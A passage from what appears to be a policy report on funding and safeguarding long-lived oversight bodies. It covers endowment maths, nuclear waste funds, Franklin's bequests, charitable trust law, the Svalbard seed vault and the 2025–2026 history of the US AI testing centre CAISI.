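*rC* = *B* + *gC*, which gives *C* = *B*/(*r* − *g*)

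An office that costs $10 million a year needs an endowment of $200 million if the return is 5% and its real costs stay flat. If those costs grow by 3% a year, it needs $500 million, because the trustees must reinvest three of every five dollars they earn.

| Real return | Costs stay flat | Costs grow 1% a year | Costs grow 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $250 million | $500 million |
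| 4% | $250 million | $333 million | $1 billion |
| 3% | $333 million | $500 million | No finite fund is enough |

No finite fund can pay costs forever if they grow as fast as its returns. An AI testing office could face this problem because it needs skilled staff, whose pay tends to rise faster than prices, and computing power to test ever larger models. Founders who misjudge the return or the growth of costs by one percentage point may raise only half of what they need.

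A fund needs less money if it only has to last for a fixed period. With a 5% annual return and costs growing 3% a year, covering 50 years takes about $309 million, compared with $500 million to cover costs indefinitely. Even if costs grew 5% a year, about $476 million would be enough for 50 years.

Some endowments have done well. In 1994 the Swedish state gave 6 billion kronor to a new foundation for strategic research, SSF. Its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, shows that it had paid out 18.6 billion kronor in grants by the end of 2025 and still had 12.4 billion. Swedish prices rose by roughly 70% over that time, so the capital grew even after inflation. But those were mostly good decades for investors, and a foundation can cut its grants after a bad year more easily than an inspectorate can cut back its inspections.

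The formula also assumes the same return every year. Suppose the $200 million fund loses 20% in its first year and then earns exactly 5% a year. After the first payment it holds $150 million, which earns only $7.5 million the next year. If the office keeps spending $10 million a year, the fund will run out in its thirtieth year. Volatility slows growth even when the average return is unchanged. A fund that gains 25% one year and loses 15% the next averages 5% a year but grows only 6.25% over the two years, compared with 10.25% at a steady 5%.

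Each year, American universities usually spend 4% or 5% of their endowment's average value over the past few years. That protects the capital by cutting the budget after a crash, when the government is also likely to be short of money. A steward whose work can't wait needs a larger fund or a reserve.

### The money America can't reach

An earmarked fund holds money that a government has collected and legally reserved for one purpose. The US Nuclear Waste Fund is an example. From 1983, power companies paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, about $750 million a year, and most passed the cost on to their customers. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*, the balance reached $51.4 billion in September 2025. The fund earned $1.9 billion that year. The whole waste programme spent $22 million, nearly $8 million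 of it from general taxation instead of the fund.

The 1982 law named the uses of the money but did not authorise anyone to spend it. The Energy Department can use the fees only after Congress appropriates them in a separate law, as Bearden explained to a House subcommittee in *Nuclear Waste Fund* (2015). Congress wanted this yearly vote so it could control the programme. The Blue Ribbon Commission's *Report to the Secretary of Energy* (2012) argues that Congress never meant the vote to limit the money available, and that later budget laws created that limit.

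Those laws were meant to reduce the federal deficit. After the first, in 1985, the White House budget office put the fund's income and spending in separate parts of the budget. It counted the fees as a reduction in the spending controlled by permanent laws, and work on the repository as spending that Congress votes on each year. From 1987, that yearly spending shared a cap with other domestic programmes.

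If the companies paid in $750 million and the department wanted to spend the same amount on a repository, Congress would still have to take $750 million from other programmes under the cap, because under the budget rules the fees counted elsewhere. Congress couldn't use fees from earlier years to get around the cap either, because they had already reduced the reported deficit in the year they arrived.

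The fund holds government securities rather than cash, because the Treasury borrowed the money and gave it securities in return. The $51.4 billion is therefore a debt that one part of the government owes another, and to pay it the government would have to tax, borrow or cut other spending. Bearden lists four other American funds with the same structure, including those for maintaining harbours and cleaning up toxic sites. The reservation prevents Congress from formally charging other programmes to the fund, but it gives the waste programme no right to draw on the fund.

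The fee ended because of a lawsuit. The law required the energy secretary to check each year whether the fee was too high or too low. The department had abandoned Yucca Mountain, so it could no longer base this check on that site's costs, and the law did not allow it to assume any other site. The department told the court that the fund might finish with anything from a $2 trillion shortfall to a $4.9 trillion surplus.

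Judge Laurence Silberman called that range "absolutely useless". His opinion in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (Silberman, 2013) ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero until the department followed the existing law or Congress passed a new plan. The department proposed the zero fee in January 2014. Power Magazine reported that the change would take effect after 90 days unless Congress acted, and collection stopped on 16 May.

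The companies must still pay for disposal eventually. Silberman conceded that stopping the fee might shift the cost to later electricity customers. Interest has helped nearly double the fund's balance since 2012, and Congress votes about $12 million a year for looking after the programme. The Department of Energy (2025) spends this on tasks such as auditing the fund, legal work and guarding the empty site.

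In 2012 the Blue Ribbon Commission proposed a workaround that needed no new law. Power companies would pay the government only what Congress appropriated that year and put the rest of the fee in locked accounts at outside banks. The fee ended before anyone set up such accounts. *The Path Forward for Nuclear Waste in the U.S.* (Barrett, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger change. A new company led by the reactor owners would receive the fund's interest automatically, about $1.8 billion a year, and later the capital. A 2020 law provides a precedent by letting the government spend certain money on national parks without a further vote.

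A yearly vote gives elected politicians a way to stop a project, as they did with one that Nevada had opposed for decades. A company with a guaranteed income would be harder to stop if it did the job badly. Barrett and colleagues want an independent committee to watch the company, but they could not agree on whether the company's board should choose the committee's members.

### How Sweden and Finland hold the money

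The Blue Ribbon Commission cites a 2005 comparison of eleven countries in which only the American legislature directly controlled spending on nuclear waste every year. Dekker and van Est found that some European countries hold the money in a dedicated body, some within another organisation and some in the state budget.

Sweden's waste fund is a separate government authority. The government appoints its board, including two members whom the fee-paying companies suggest, and another agency administers the fund. Every three years SKB, the industry's waste company, estimates the remaining costs. The National Debt Office checks the estimate and proposes new fees, and the government sets them. By contrast, the American fee stayed at a tenth of a cent for three decades.

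Each Swedish reactor company pays its own rate into its own share of the fund. In a June 2026 draft, the debt office, Riksgälden (2026), proposed a fee for Forsmark of 3.1 öre (hundredths of a krona) per kilowatt-hour for 2027–2029. *Debt Office's proposed nuclear waste fees for 2024–2026* (Swedish National Debt Office, 2023) put the rate at 4.5 öre. Barsebäck no longer produces electricity, so its owner pays a fixed sum instead, which would rise under the draft from 264 million to 296 million kronor a year.

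The companies must also provide guarantees in case they can't pay later fees or the work costs more than expected. SKB put the guarantees at 81 billion kronor in 2025. The fund held 82.9 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Waste Fund's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), so the guarantees could nearly double the money available. In the United States, some companies still haven't paid the one-time fee for fuel they used before April 1983. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* shows about $2.8 billion outstanding in eight states, nearly half of it in Illinois.

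Finland uses its fund mainly as security. Posiva's owners pay for current work themselves, and they must also keep enough in a state-run fund outside the government budget to cover the remaining work. As they complete the work, the estimated cost of what remains falls and the fund returns money to them. If an owner went bankrupt, the state would have the money to finish the job. Finnish law has also let the owners borrow back much of what they pay in. This makes the arrangement cheaper for them, but the fund's safety then depends partly on their collateral.

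| | Where the money is | Who releases it | If the estimated cost rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A Treasury account | Congress, by yearly vote | The energy secretary can propose a higher fee, but there has been no fee since 2014 |
| Sweden | A separate government authority | A government agency, as the work is done | The government can raise fees and guarantees |
| Finland | A state-run fund outside the budget | The fund, as the remaining cost falls | The owners pay in more |

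Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund lost an average of 1.93% a year after inflation over the five years to 2024. Until 2018 it could not buy shares or corporate bonds, and it must still keep at least 60% of each company's money in low-risk assets, mostly government and mortgage bonds. Kärnavfallsfonden's *Hemställan om förordningsändring* (2025), the fund's request for looser rules, reports that the low-risk part earned an average of 0.3% a year from 2019 to 2024, while the riskier part earned 10.3%. The low-risk part lost 8.9% in 2022.

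A fund that avoids risky investments can therefore fail slowly by losing purchasing power. The Swedish fund wants to hold more high-quality corporate bonds and expects the changes to add about 15 billion kronor to its returns, in today's money. That figure is a model forecast, and six good years for shares are a poor basis for a plan that runs for at least another sixty years.

Neither Nordic fund has faced a government determined to take its money, and either country's parliament could change the law that protects its fund. The principle that producers pay may also weaken. World Nuclear News reports in *Swedish state to take stake in nuclear development firm* that the Swedish government wants to agree with Videberg Kraft, a company planning new reactors, on how to divide the fixed costs of a new waste programme.

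### Franklin's 200-year loans

A fund can also outlast the need it was meant to serve. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each, to be lent at 5% interest to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship. Franklin had been an apprentice himself, and borrowed money had helped him set up as a printer.

Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years. After the second century, each fund would hold about £4 million, which the city and its state would share.

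Franklin's funds for Boston and Philadelphia each started with roughly $4,400. After a century, Boston's held about $390,000 and Philadelphia's about $90,000, so Boston's had earned about 4.6% a year and Philadelphia's about 3%. That difference of about one and a half percentage points left Boston with more than four times as much. By 1990, Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, but Franklin's forecast had implied about $18 million for each.

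The loans were part of the trouble because some borrowers did not repay and, as factories replaced workshops, fewer young men served the apprenticeships that qualified them to borrow. Boston's managers put most of the money with a life insurance company instead. That was the better investment, but the fund then did little of what Franklin had created it to do. The two cities' balances alone are therefore a poor measure of how well each managed its fund.

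The bequests still did some good, mainly because Franklin had set dates for spending them. Boston used its first payment to found a trade school, which opened in 1908 and still operates. Philadelphia spent some of its money on a science museum and, after 1990, on scholarships for students learning trades. If Franklin had required the loans to continue forever, people in the 1890s and 1990s couldn't have chosen something useful for their own time.

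### When a court changes the purpose

If a donor sets no end date, a court may have to decide what to do with money whose purpose is outdated. The doctrine it applies is called cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Traditionally, the court redirects the money to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and if the donor had a general wish to do good rather than caring only about that one purpose. Many American states now also allow a change when the original purpose has become wasteful.

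Judges use this power cautiously. Beryl Buck, a widow who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, California. The shares seemed to be worth around $10 million until Shell bought the oil company. By the mid-1980s, the trust held about $400 million for one of the richest counties in the country. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court to let it help poorer counties nearby.

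In 1986 the court refused to let the foundation spend the money outside Marin. Spending it in Marin was neither impossible nor impracticable, and the judge did not accept that the possibility of doing more good elsewhere was reason enough to move it. The foundation gave up the trust, and a new foundation in Marin took it over. Some of the money later paid for a research institute on ageing in Marin, whose work can help people anywhere.

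Albert Barnes set up the Barnes Foundation and built a gallery in Merion, outside Philadelphia, for his collection of Renoirs, Cézannes and Matisses. The foundation's rules forbade the trustees to lend, sell or even rearrange the paintings. Barnes also limited how they could invest the endowment, and by about 2000 poor investment returns and lawsuits had nearly emptied it. Other foundations offered about $150 million if the collection moved to central Philadelphia, and in 2004 a judge allowed the move.

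Strictly speaking, the judge used a related doctrine called deviation, which lets a court change the conditions of a trust to save its purpose. The new gallery opened in 2012 and reproduces the old rooms, with the paintings arranged as Barnes left them. Critics still regard the move as a betrayal and argued that the trustees could have raised enough money to stay in Merion.

Buck's trustees had plenty of money and could not change the trust's purpose, while the Barnes trustees were allowed to make changes because they were nearly broke. A donor who wants a purpose to last therefore has to provide enough money to carry it out. The wording of an AI oversight trust matters too, because a trust to "test chatbots for dangerous answers" could become useless within ten years but still be possible to carry out, and a court might then refuse to change it.

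### Seizure and taxation

Governments don't have to start from the donor's wishes, as courts usually do. In 1535 Henry VIII's officials surveyed the income of the English church to tax it, which also gave the Crown a list of what the monasteries owned. Between 1536 and 1540 the government closed about 800 religious houses and took their land, much of which it soon sold to pay for wars.

Laws of 1545 and 1547 then let the Crown seize the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the souls of the dead. Their founders had expected the prayers to continue until the Last Judgment. The new Protestant government considered the prayers superstitious and took the money, although it gave some to schools. It spared the Oxford and Cambridge colleges, which were also rich but had defenders at court and did work the government still valued.

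Modern democracies seize savings too. In 2010 and 2011 Hungary's government took over nearly all of the country's private pension funds, worth about $14 billion, by threatening savers who stayed in them with the loss of future state pension rights. A waste fund may be a little safer, because a government that takes it will still have to deal with the waste. But this protection is limited. The American government borrowed its waste fund's money and spent it on other things, even though it still had the waste to deal with.

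Taxation is slower and more common. In 2017 Congress placed a 1.4% tax on the investment income of the richest private universities. In 2025 it raised the top rate to 8%, for tax years beginning after that December. The new rates apply to universities with at least 3,000 tuition-paying students:

| Endowment per student | Tax on investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| $750,000 to $2 million | 4% |
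| More than $2 million | 8% |

A tax of this size can substantially raise the capital a fund needs when its costs are rising. Suppose an endowment earns 7% a year and inflation is 2%. An 8% tax on the full return would take 0.56 percentage points, lowering the real return from 5% to about 4.4%. If costs grow 3% a year above inflation, the capital needed to sustain a $10 million budget rises from $500 million to nearly $700 million. The actual effect would be smaller, because universities pay tax on gains only when they sell an investment. Founders in 1990 had no reason to plan for such a tax, and later founders can't know how high it will go.

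### The case against perpetual funds

Some critics think governments are right to interfere with endowments. The French economist Turgot wrote in the *Encyclopédie* in 1757 that if everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, the living would have to knock tombs down to find land to farm. He thought founders could not foresee what later societies would need, though vanity often led them to try. John Stuart Mill defended endowments as a source of variety and new ideas, but he thought the state should be free to change their purpose once enough time had passed.

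The objection is stronger in a field that changes quickly. Franklin understood apprenticeships as well as anyone, yet the loans still became obsolete within a few decades. The founders of an AI trust could probably predict what the work will involve in 2060 less well than Franklin could predict the decline of apprenticeships.

Critics also point out that the managers of a perpetual fund may answer to nobody. Companies have to please customers and agencies have to persuade legislatures to renew their budgets, but trustees often choose their own successors and receive next year's money whether or not they do good work. American state attorneys general can sue trustees for breaking the rules, but not for being dull or timid. Such a fund also lacks the outside pressure on La Porte and Keller's list. A zombie institution with an endowment could last much longer than one that had to ask for money.

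The usual reply is that yearly budgets make a steward answer to today's voters and ministers, who may gain from neglecting a hazard that will hurt somebody else in fifty years. An office with its own money can tell them so without risking its budget. This is a good argument for protecting a steward's income from the next election, but a weaker one for protecting it forever.

Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, wanted donors to spend their money within a generation. His own fund helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South and closed in 1948 after spending everything, as he had required. An overseer whose task may last for centuries could not simply copy this, but its founders could fund it for one period at a time. At a 5% return and with costs growing by 3%, fifteen years of the $10 million office would cost about $125 million, a quarter of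 the cost of a permanent endowment. At the end of that period, some of its founders would still be around to judge whether it had done what they intended.

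## What does the Svalbard seed vault show about backups and shared control?

An endowment can't protect a steward from a war or a flood. Gene banks, which store seeds for plant breeders, researchers and farmers, keep copies of their collections elsewhere so that a disaster at one site is less likely to destroy everything. In 2006 a typhoon filled the main Philippine plant laboratory with mud and ruined about 70% of its collection, a researcher there told Grist. Several traditional varieties were permanently lost.

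Since 2008 Norway has offered gene banks free space in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a cold store 120 metres inside a mountain on an Arctic island. A typical sample is a sealed foil packet holding a few hundred seeds of one variety. The collection passed 1.4 million samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Another 21 gene banks and research centres added more than 16,000 samples in October. Of these, 773 came from Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026).

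Depositors keep full ownership of their seeds under a standard contract, the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021). Norway keeps the boxes sealed, can't pass the seeds to anyone else without the depositor's instructions, and must return them within a year if the depositor asks. A gene bank must also place a duplicate in another gene bank before depositing seeds, unless the vault's managers waive the rule, so the seeds in Svalbard are normally a third copy.

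These terms let governments that distrust each other use the same building. By 2013 the Vavilov Institute, which holds Russia's main seed collection, was also sending copies to Svalbard, according to *Global Ex-Situ Crop Diversity Conservation and the Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, although China's national collection was not taking part. However, sealed boxes make mistakes hard to find. NordGen, the Nordic countries' joint gene bank, reviewed its own deposits in 2023 and found that 12 samples on its lists were not in the boxes.

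The contract protects a depositor's ownership of its seeds better than its right to keep them in the vault. Norway can end a deposit with a year's notice if Norwegian policy changes, although it must then pay to return the seeds. The contract doesn't specify who may use the seeds if a depositor closes without a legal successor.

### Three partners with different jobs

Norway's agriculture ministry runs the vault with NordGen and the Crop Trust, an international organisation in Germany that raises money for gene banks. The ministry is legally responsible and pays for the building, which the state property agency Statsbygg maintains. NordGen handles the boxes and keeps a public database of their contents. The Crop Trust shares the operating costs and helps gene banks prepare and send seeds.

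The vault normally opens for deposits only three times a year. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* reports that its own work there cost 3.8 million Swedish kronor, or about €350,000. The ministry provided about half of that year's income and the Crop Trust nearly all the rest. NordGen also lists the boxes' contents on strips of film attached to the boxes, in case the database is lost.

The partners signed their first ten-year agreement in 2007. The second took effect in July 2017, and they have to renew or replace it by the middle of 2027. The arrangement has lasted through Norway's changes of government in 2013 and 2021, but no serious quarrel between the partners has tested it.

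The vault's three partners each do a different job, so they aren't backups for one another. If Norway closed the vault, NordGen and the Crop Trust would have nowhere to put the seeds. Sharing control mainly gives each partner a reason to watch the others. According to FAO's *International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture*, Norway also reports every two years to the Plant Treaty's governing body, so the depositors' governments can ask questions too.

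### The Crop Trust's endowment

Most of the money from the Crop Trust's endowment is meant for working gene banks, which need staff, electricity and fields every year. The fund was worth $398 million at the end of 2025, according to the trust's *Annual Report 2025*. Its target is $850 million, which would provide $34 million a year at a payout of 4%. The trust applies that percentage to the fund's average value over three years. Many American universities also use an average over several years.

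*Future Funding of CGIAR Genebanks* (2018) set a goal of raising the Crop Trust's endowment to $500 million by 2022, which the trust missed. In a later financing strategy, the trust admitted that the endowment would not reach $850 million until 2050 at its current pace, and it planned a seven-year campaign to speed this up. To reach $850 million by the end of 2030, the endowment would now have to grow by about 16% a year after payouts. That target is in 2022 prices, so inflation has already raised the amount needed.

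Until then, gene banks depend heavily on money that donors can stop giving. By the end of 2022 the endowment had paid about $45 million to the 11 gene banks of CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres. The trust had also received about $195 million from CGIAR's donors as temporary funding for their basic running costs.

### Rebuilding a collection from Aleppo

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept its main gene bank in Aleppo, Syria. The bank held old varieties and wild relatives of crops such as wheat, barley and lentils, many of them from the region where farming began. ICARDA was one of the vault's first depositors, as Westengen, Lusty and colleagues recount in *Safeguarding a global seed heritage from Syria to Svalbard*. It sent the vault 116,484 samples between 2008 and 2014, according to the Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000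 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* (2017).

The civil war cut researchers off from the seeds before it destroyed any large part of the collection. ICARDA says the 141,000 samples in Aleppo were still in safe storage in 2015, but its staff could no longer regrow them or send them to breeders. That year it became the first depositor to ask for seeds back. It withdrew 38,073 samples in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and 24,057 in 2019, which together were all the samples it had sent by 2014.

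ICARDA used the seeds to set up new gene banks in Lebanon and Morocco. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* reports that seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well, and that by the third withdrawal ICARDA had returned 42,729 newly grown samples to Svalbard. ICARDA was still making deposits in June 2026.

The vault worked as its designers had promised, and it needed very little attention for these seeds. But the rescue depended on ICARDA surviving outside Syria, with staff who knew the crops and donors who would pay for the work. By 2017 the Crop Trust had spent only a little over $75,000 on shipping the seeds. Regrowing them was much harder because it took large areas of land and years of work.

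The backup was also incomplete. ICARDA had sent Svalbard about 25,000 fewer samples than it held in Aleppo, though ICARDA had some copies in other international gene banks, according to *Genebanks at Risk*. The war began three years after the vault opened, and a gene bank that waited for a clear threat before copying its collection might have been too late.

### Water in the tunnel

The vault's designers expected it to protect the seeds without much human help. Machines cool the storage rooms to –18°C, and the surrounding permafrost was supposed to keep the seeds frozen if the machines failed. In October 2016, during unusually warm and wet weather, a lot of water ran into the access tunnel.

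The water didn't reach the seeds. In May 2017 the Norwegian government said that the seeds were safe and that pumps were working around the clock. Hege Njaa Aschim, a government spokeswoman, said the vault was supposed to operate without human help, "but now we are watching the seed vault 24 hours a day". The Independent's *Arctic 'Doomsday' vault stronghold for world's seeds flooded after permafrost melts* quotes her as saying that the planners had not expected the permafrost to disappear or the weather to become so extreme.

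The tunnel had had some leaks before. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *10 year technical and financial report 2007–2016* (2017) mentions earlier steps to keep water out. High North News' *Seed vault not endangered challenging manageable Statsbygg says* reports that Statsbygg attributed the leaks to permafrost not forming around the tunnel as expected after construction.

Statsbygg moved a transformer out of the tunnel because it gave off heat, rebuilt the tunnel in watertight concrete, and put up a separate building for the power and cooling equipment. When the work was nearly complete, Statsbygg expected it to cost about 120 million Norwegian kroner (roughly €12 million), according to High North News' *Svalbard Seed Vault Reparations Nearly Complete*. That is more than thirty times what NordGen spent on the vault in 2025. New cooling equipment now helps keep the ground around the tunnel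 frozen.

The rock and the distance from the entrance protected the seeds, so some headlines exaggerated the leak. But one of the main assumptions behind the vault's design failed within nine years of opening. A store that needs little attention in an ordinary year still needs somebody to notice when conditions change, and an owner who can pay for a large repair at short notice. Norway could afford the repair, but a gene bank with a small fixed income might have had to wait.

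### Why the vault needs living gene banks

Even frozen seeds eventually die. Norway asks for seeds that should keep germinating for at least ten years, and many will last much longer, but nobody knows exactly how long each crop's seeds will survive in the vault. In 2025 NordGen finished setting up a 100-year experiment on 14 crops. Scientists will test the first samples in 2030.

The contract leaves the testing and regrowing of seeds to the depositors. If a gene bank stops doing this, its copy in Svalbard will eventually die too, though the sealed boxes will look the same from the outside. Ola Westengen, a former coordinator of the vault, said in Mongabay's *Through war, wildfire and pandemic, the world's seed vaults hold strong* (2020) that people wrongly imagine it as a time capsule. NordGen now says replacing the oldest samples will be crucial in the coming years.

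The best-known defence of a seed collection took place without a vault like Svalbard's. German forces besieged Leningrad from September 1941 to January 1944, and hundreds of thousands of people starved. Staff at the city's plant institute, later named after its former director Nikolai Vavilov, guarded large stocks of edible seeds and tubers and refused to eat them. At least nine of the staff died, including a rice specialist. In 1942 the staff also planted some of the potatoes, because tubers don't keep for years as dry seeds do.

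The Soviet secret police had arrested Vavilov, who built the collection, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. His colleagues still kept to the institute's mission. La Porte and Keller's list includes this kind of commitment among staff, but no planner should count on people starving to protect a collection. The story may also be famous partly because the seeds survived.

Budget cuts can do slower damage in peacetime. In February 2025 the US Department of Agriculture dismissed thousands of probationary employees, including some who looked after the national seed collections. A few weeks later, a federal board ordered the department to reinstate them temporarily. The copies of American seeds in Svalbard were unaffected, but they can't replace technicians who know how and when to regrow each plant.

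Sudan's national gene bank has had to rebuild during a civil war. The Crop Trust and the Plant Treaty run an emergency reserve that helped the bank send another 982 samples in June 2026, according to the Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Such a reserve can pay out much faster than an ordinary grant, which matters because a gene bank in a war may have only weeks to move its seeds.

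Many poorer gene banks can't afford to make copies even in peacetime. Of the 131 institutions that have deposited seeds since the vault opened, 38 made their first deposits in 2023–25, when the Crop Trust and the Plant Treaty were paying for much of the work. Some others still have no backup. The Philippine laboratory that lost most of its collection in 2006 has sent about half as many samples as it would like, because climate change has made the plants harder to grow.

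### How much safety do copies add?

Suppose three custodians each hold a complete copy of a collection, and each has a 2% chance of failing every year. Each then has about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years (see the earlier survival table) and a 64% chance of failing within that time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64, or about 26%, so the chance that at least one lasts is about 74%.

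Custodians are less independent if they share a funder or a government. Suppose half of each one's yearly risk comes from a single cause that would end all three, such as the loss of a common funder. The chance of avoiding that cause for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Each custodian also has a 61% chance of surviving its own problems, so the chance that at least one of the three does is about 94%. The overall chance that at least one custodian lasts 50 years is therefore 61% times 94%, or about 57%, compared with 74% for independent custodians.

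| Share of each custodian's risk that is common to all | At least one of three lasts 50 years | At least one of ten lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 99% |
| A quarter | 66% | 78% |
| Half | 57% | 60% |
| All | 36% | 36% |

Adding custodians helps a great deal when their risks are separate, but when half the risk is shared, going from three custodians to ten adds only about three percentage points. Finding one custodian with a different funder would be better.

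The vault and its depositors share a good deal of risk. Norway owns the vault, pays about half of NordGen's costs there, and funds a ten-year Crop Trust project that helps gene banks regrow seeds and send them to Svalbard. Public bodies have provided more than 95% of the contributions to the Crop Trust. A long recession or broad cuts to foreign aid could therefore hurt the vault and many of its depositors at the same time. The Crop Trust's endowment gives some protection because donors can't easily take back what they have given, but a recession would probably reduce its value too. A warming climate also threatens both the vault's permafrost and the fields where gene banks grow new seed.

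These figures also assume that nobody replaces a lost copy, but ICARDA did replace its copies. Suppose the three custodians are independent and the survivors can always restore a failed one within five years. In a typical year, there is about a 6% chance that one of the three will fail. The collection is then lost only if the other two both fail within the next five years, which has a chance of about 0.9%. Over 50 years, the risk of losing everything is about 3%, compared with 26% without repairs. That estimate is optimistic, because ICARDA's rebuilding has taken longer than five years and a shared crisis could stop the survivors from helping.

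Three national AI testing offices could similarly back one another up by keeping copies of each other's tests and incident records. They would still share a serious risk if they all relied on the same few companies for early access to new models, because one company could cut all three off from its models by changing its policy.

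## How well have AI oversight bodies held up so far?

The American and British AI testing offices share some of their work. On 23 July 2026 they published a joint study of how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could carry out cyberattacks (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Earlier that week, news broke that the American office's director was resigning after three months. Both offices date from 2023 and neither can force a company to do anything, but the British one has had much steadier support. The European Union's AI Office is slightly younger and has legal powers. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also have their own bodies that are supposed to hold them to their missions.

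### A new name and a wider mission

CAISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a few days after Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Commerce Department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Congress passed no law to create it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before release, and that autumn the institute published the results of its first joint tests with its British counterpart.

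When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) announced that the centre would stay within the agency and become the AI industry's main point of contact in the government.

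The centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also gives it the tasks of comparing American systems with those of adversaries and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It therefore has to both look for faults in American models and defend their makers abroad. The Energy Department's nuclear office has a similar conflict, because it both promotes reactors and manages their waste.

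At first the renaming did less harm than many had feared. Observers had expected the centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Chris MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission. The centre's consortium of outside organisations kept "safety" in its name a little longer. In May 2026 NIST dropped the word and broadened the consortium's work to include promoting American AI, as ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports.

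### The troubles of 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House had Burns removed four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term.

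In May the centre announced that more companies had agreed to testing. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

Some of the work the centre might have done then went to other parts of government. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

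News reports have sometimes exaggerated this halt. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's publication list includes several later items. Besides the Kimi K3 study, the centre assessed two Chinese models from Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.3 assessment appeared on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The centre has also issued guidance for testers, including a draft open for comment until February 2027.

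Public assessments of American models seem to be missing. The evaluations that the centre published between its 2025 renaming and the halt also seem to have covered only Chinese models, so the halt may have removed less than the headlines suggested. But it also ended the prospect of an independent public report on the models that most Americans use. The assessments of Chinese models became narrower too. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked why they no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

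The centre also had little influence on the year's largest decisions about AI models. The government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on what it could do. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mainly on a contest between senior officials and business leaders whom the president listened to.

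Fall resigned in July, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. Members of both parties have complained about the centre's treatment. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and, where possible, publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). La Porte and Keller thought institutions needed this kind of outside pressure, but these complaints could not oblige the administration to change anything.

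### Closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

That day the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, at about the time Burns lost the job, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

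In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear whether the formal move reported by The Information has happened.

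Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The events of the spring give this argument some support, because the centre had tested an important model but had little effect on the decision.

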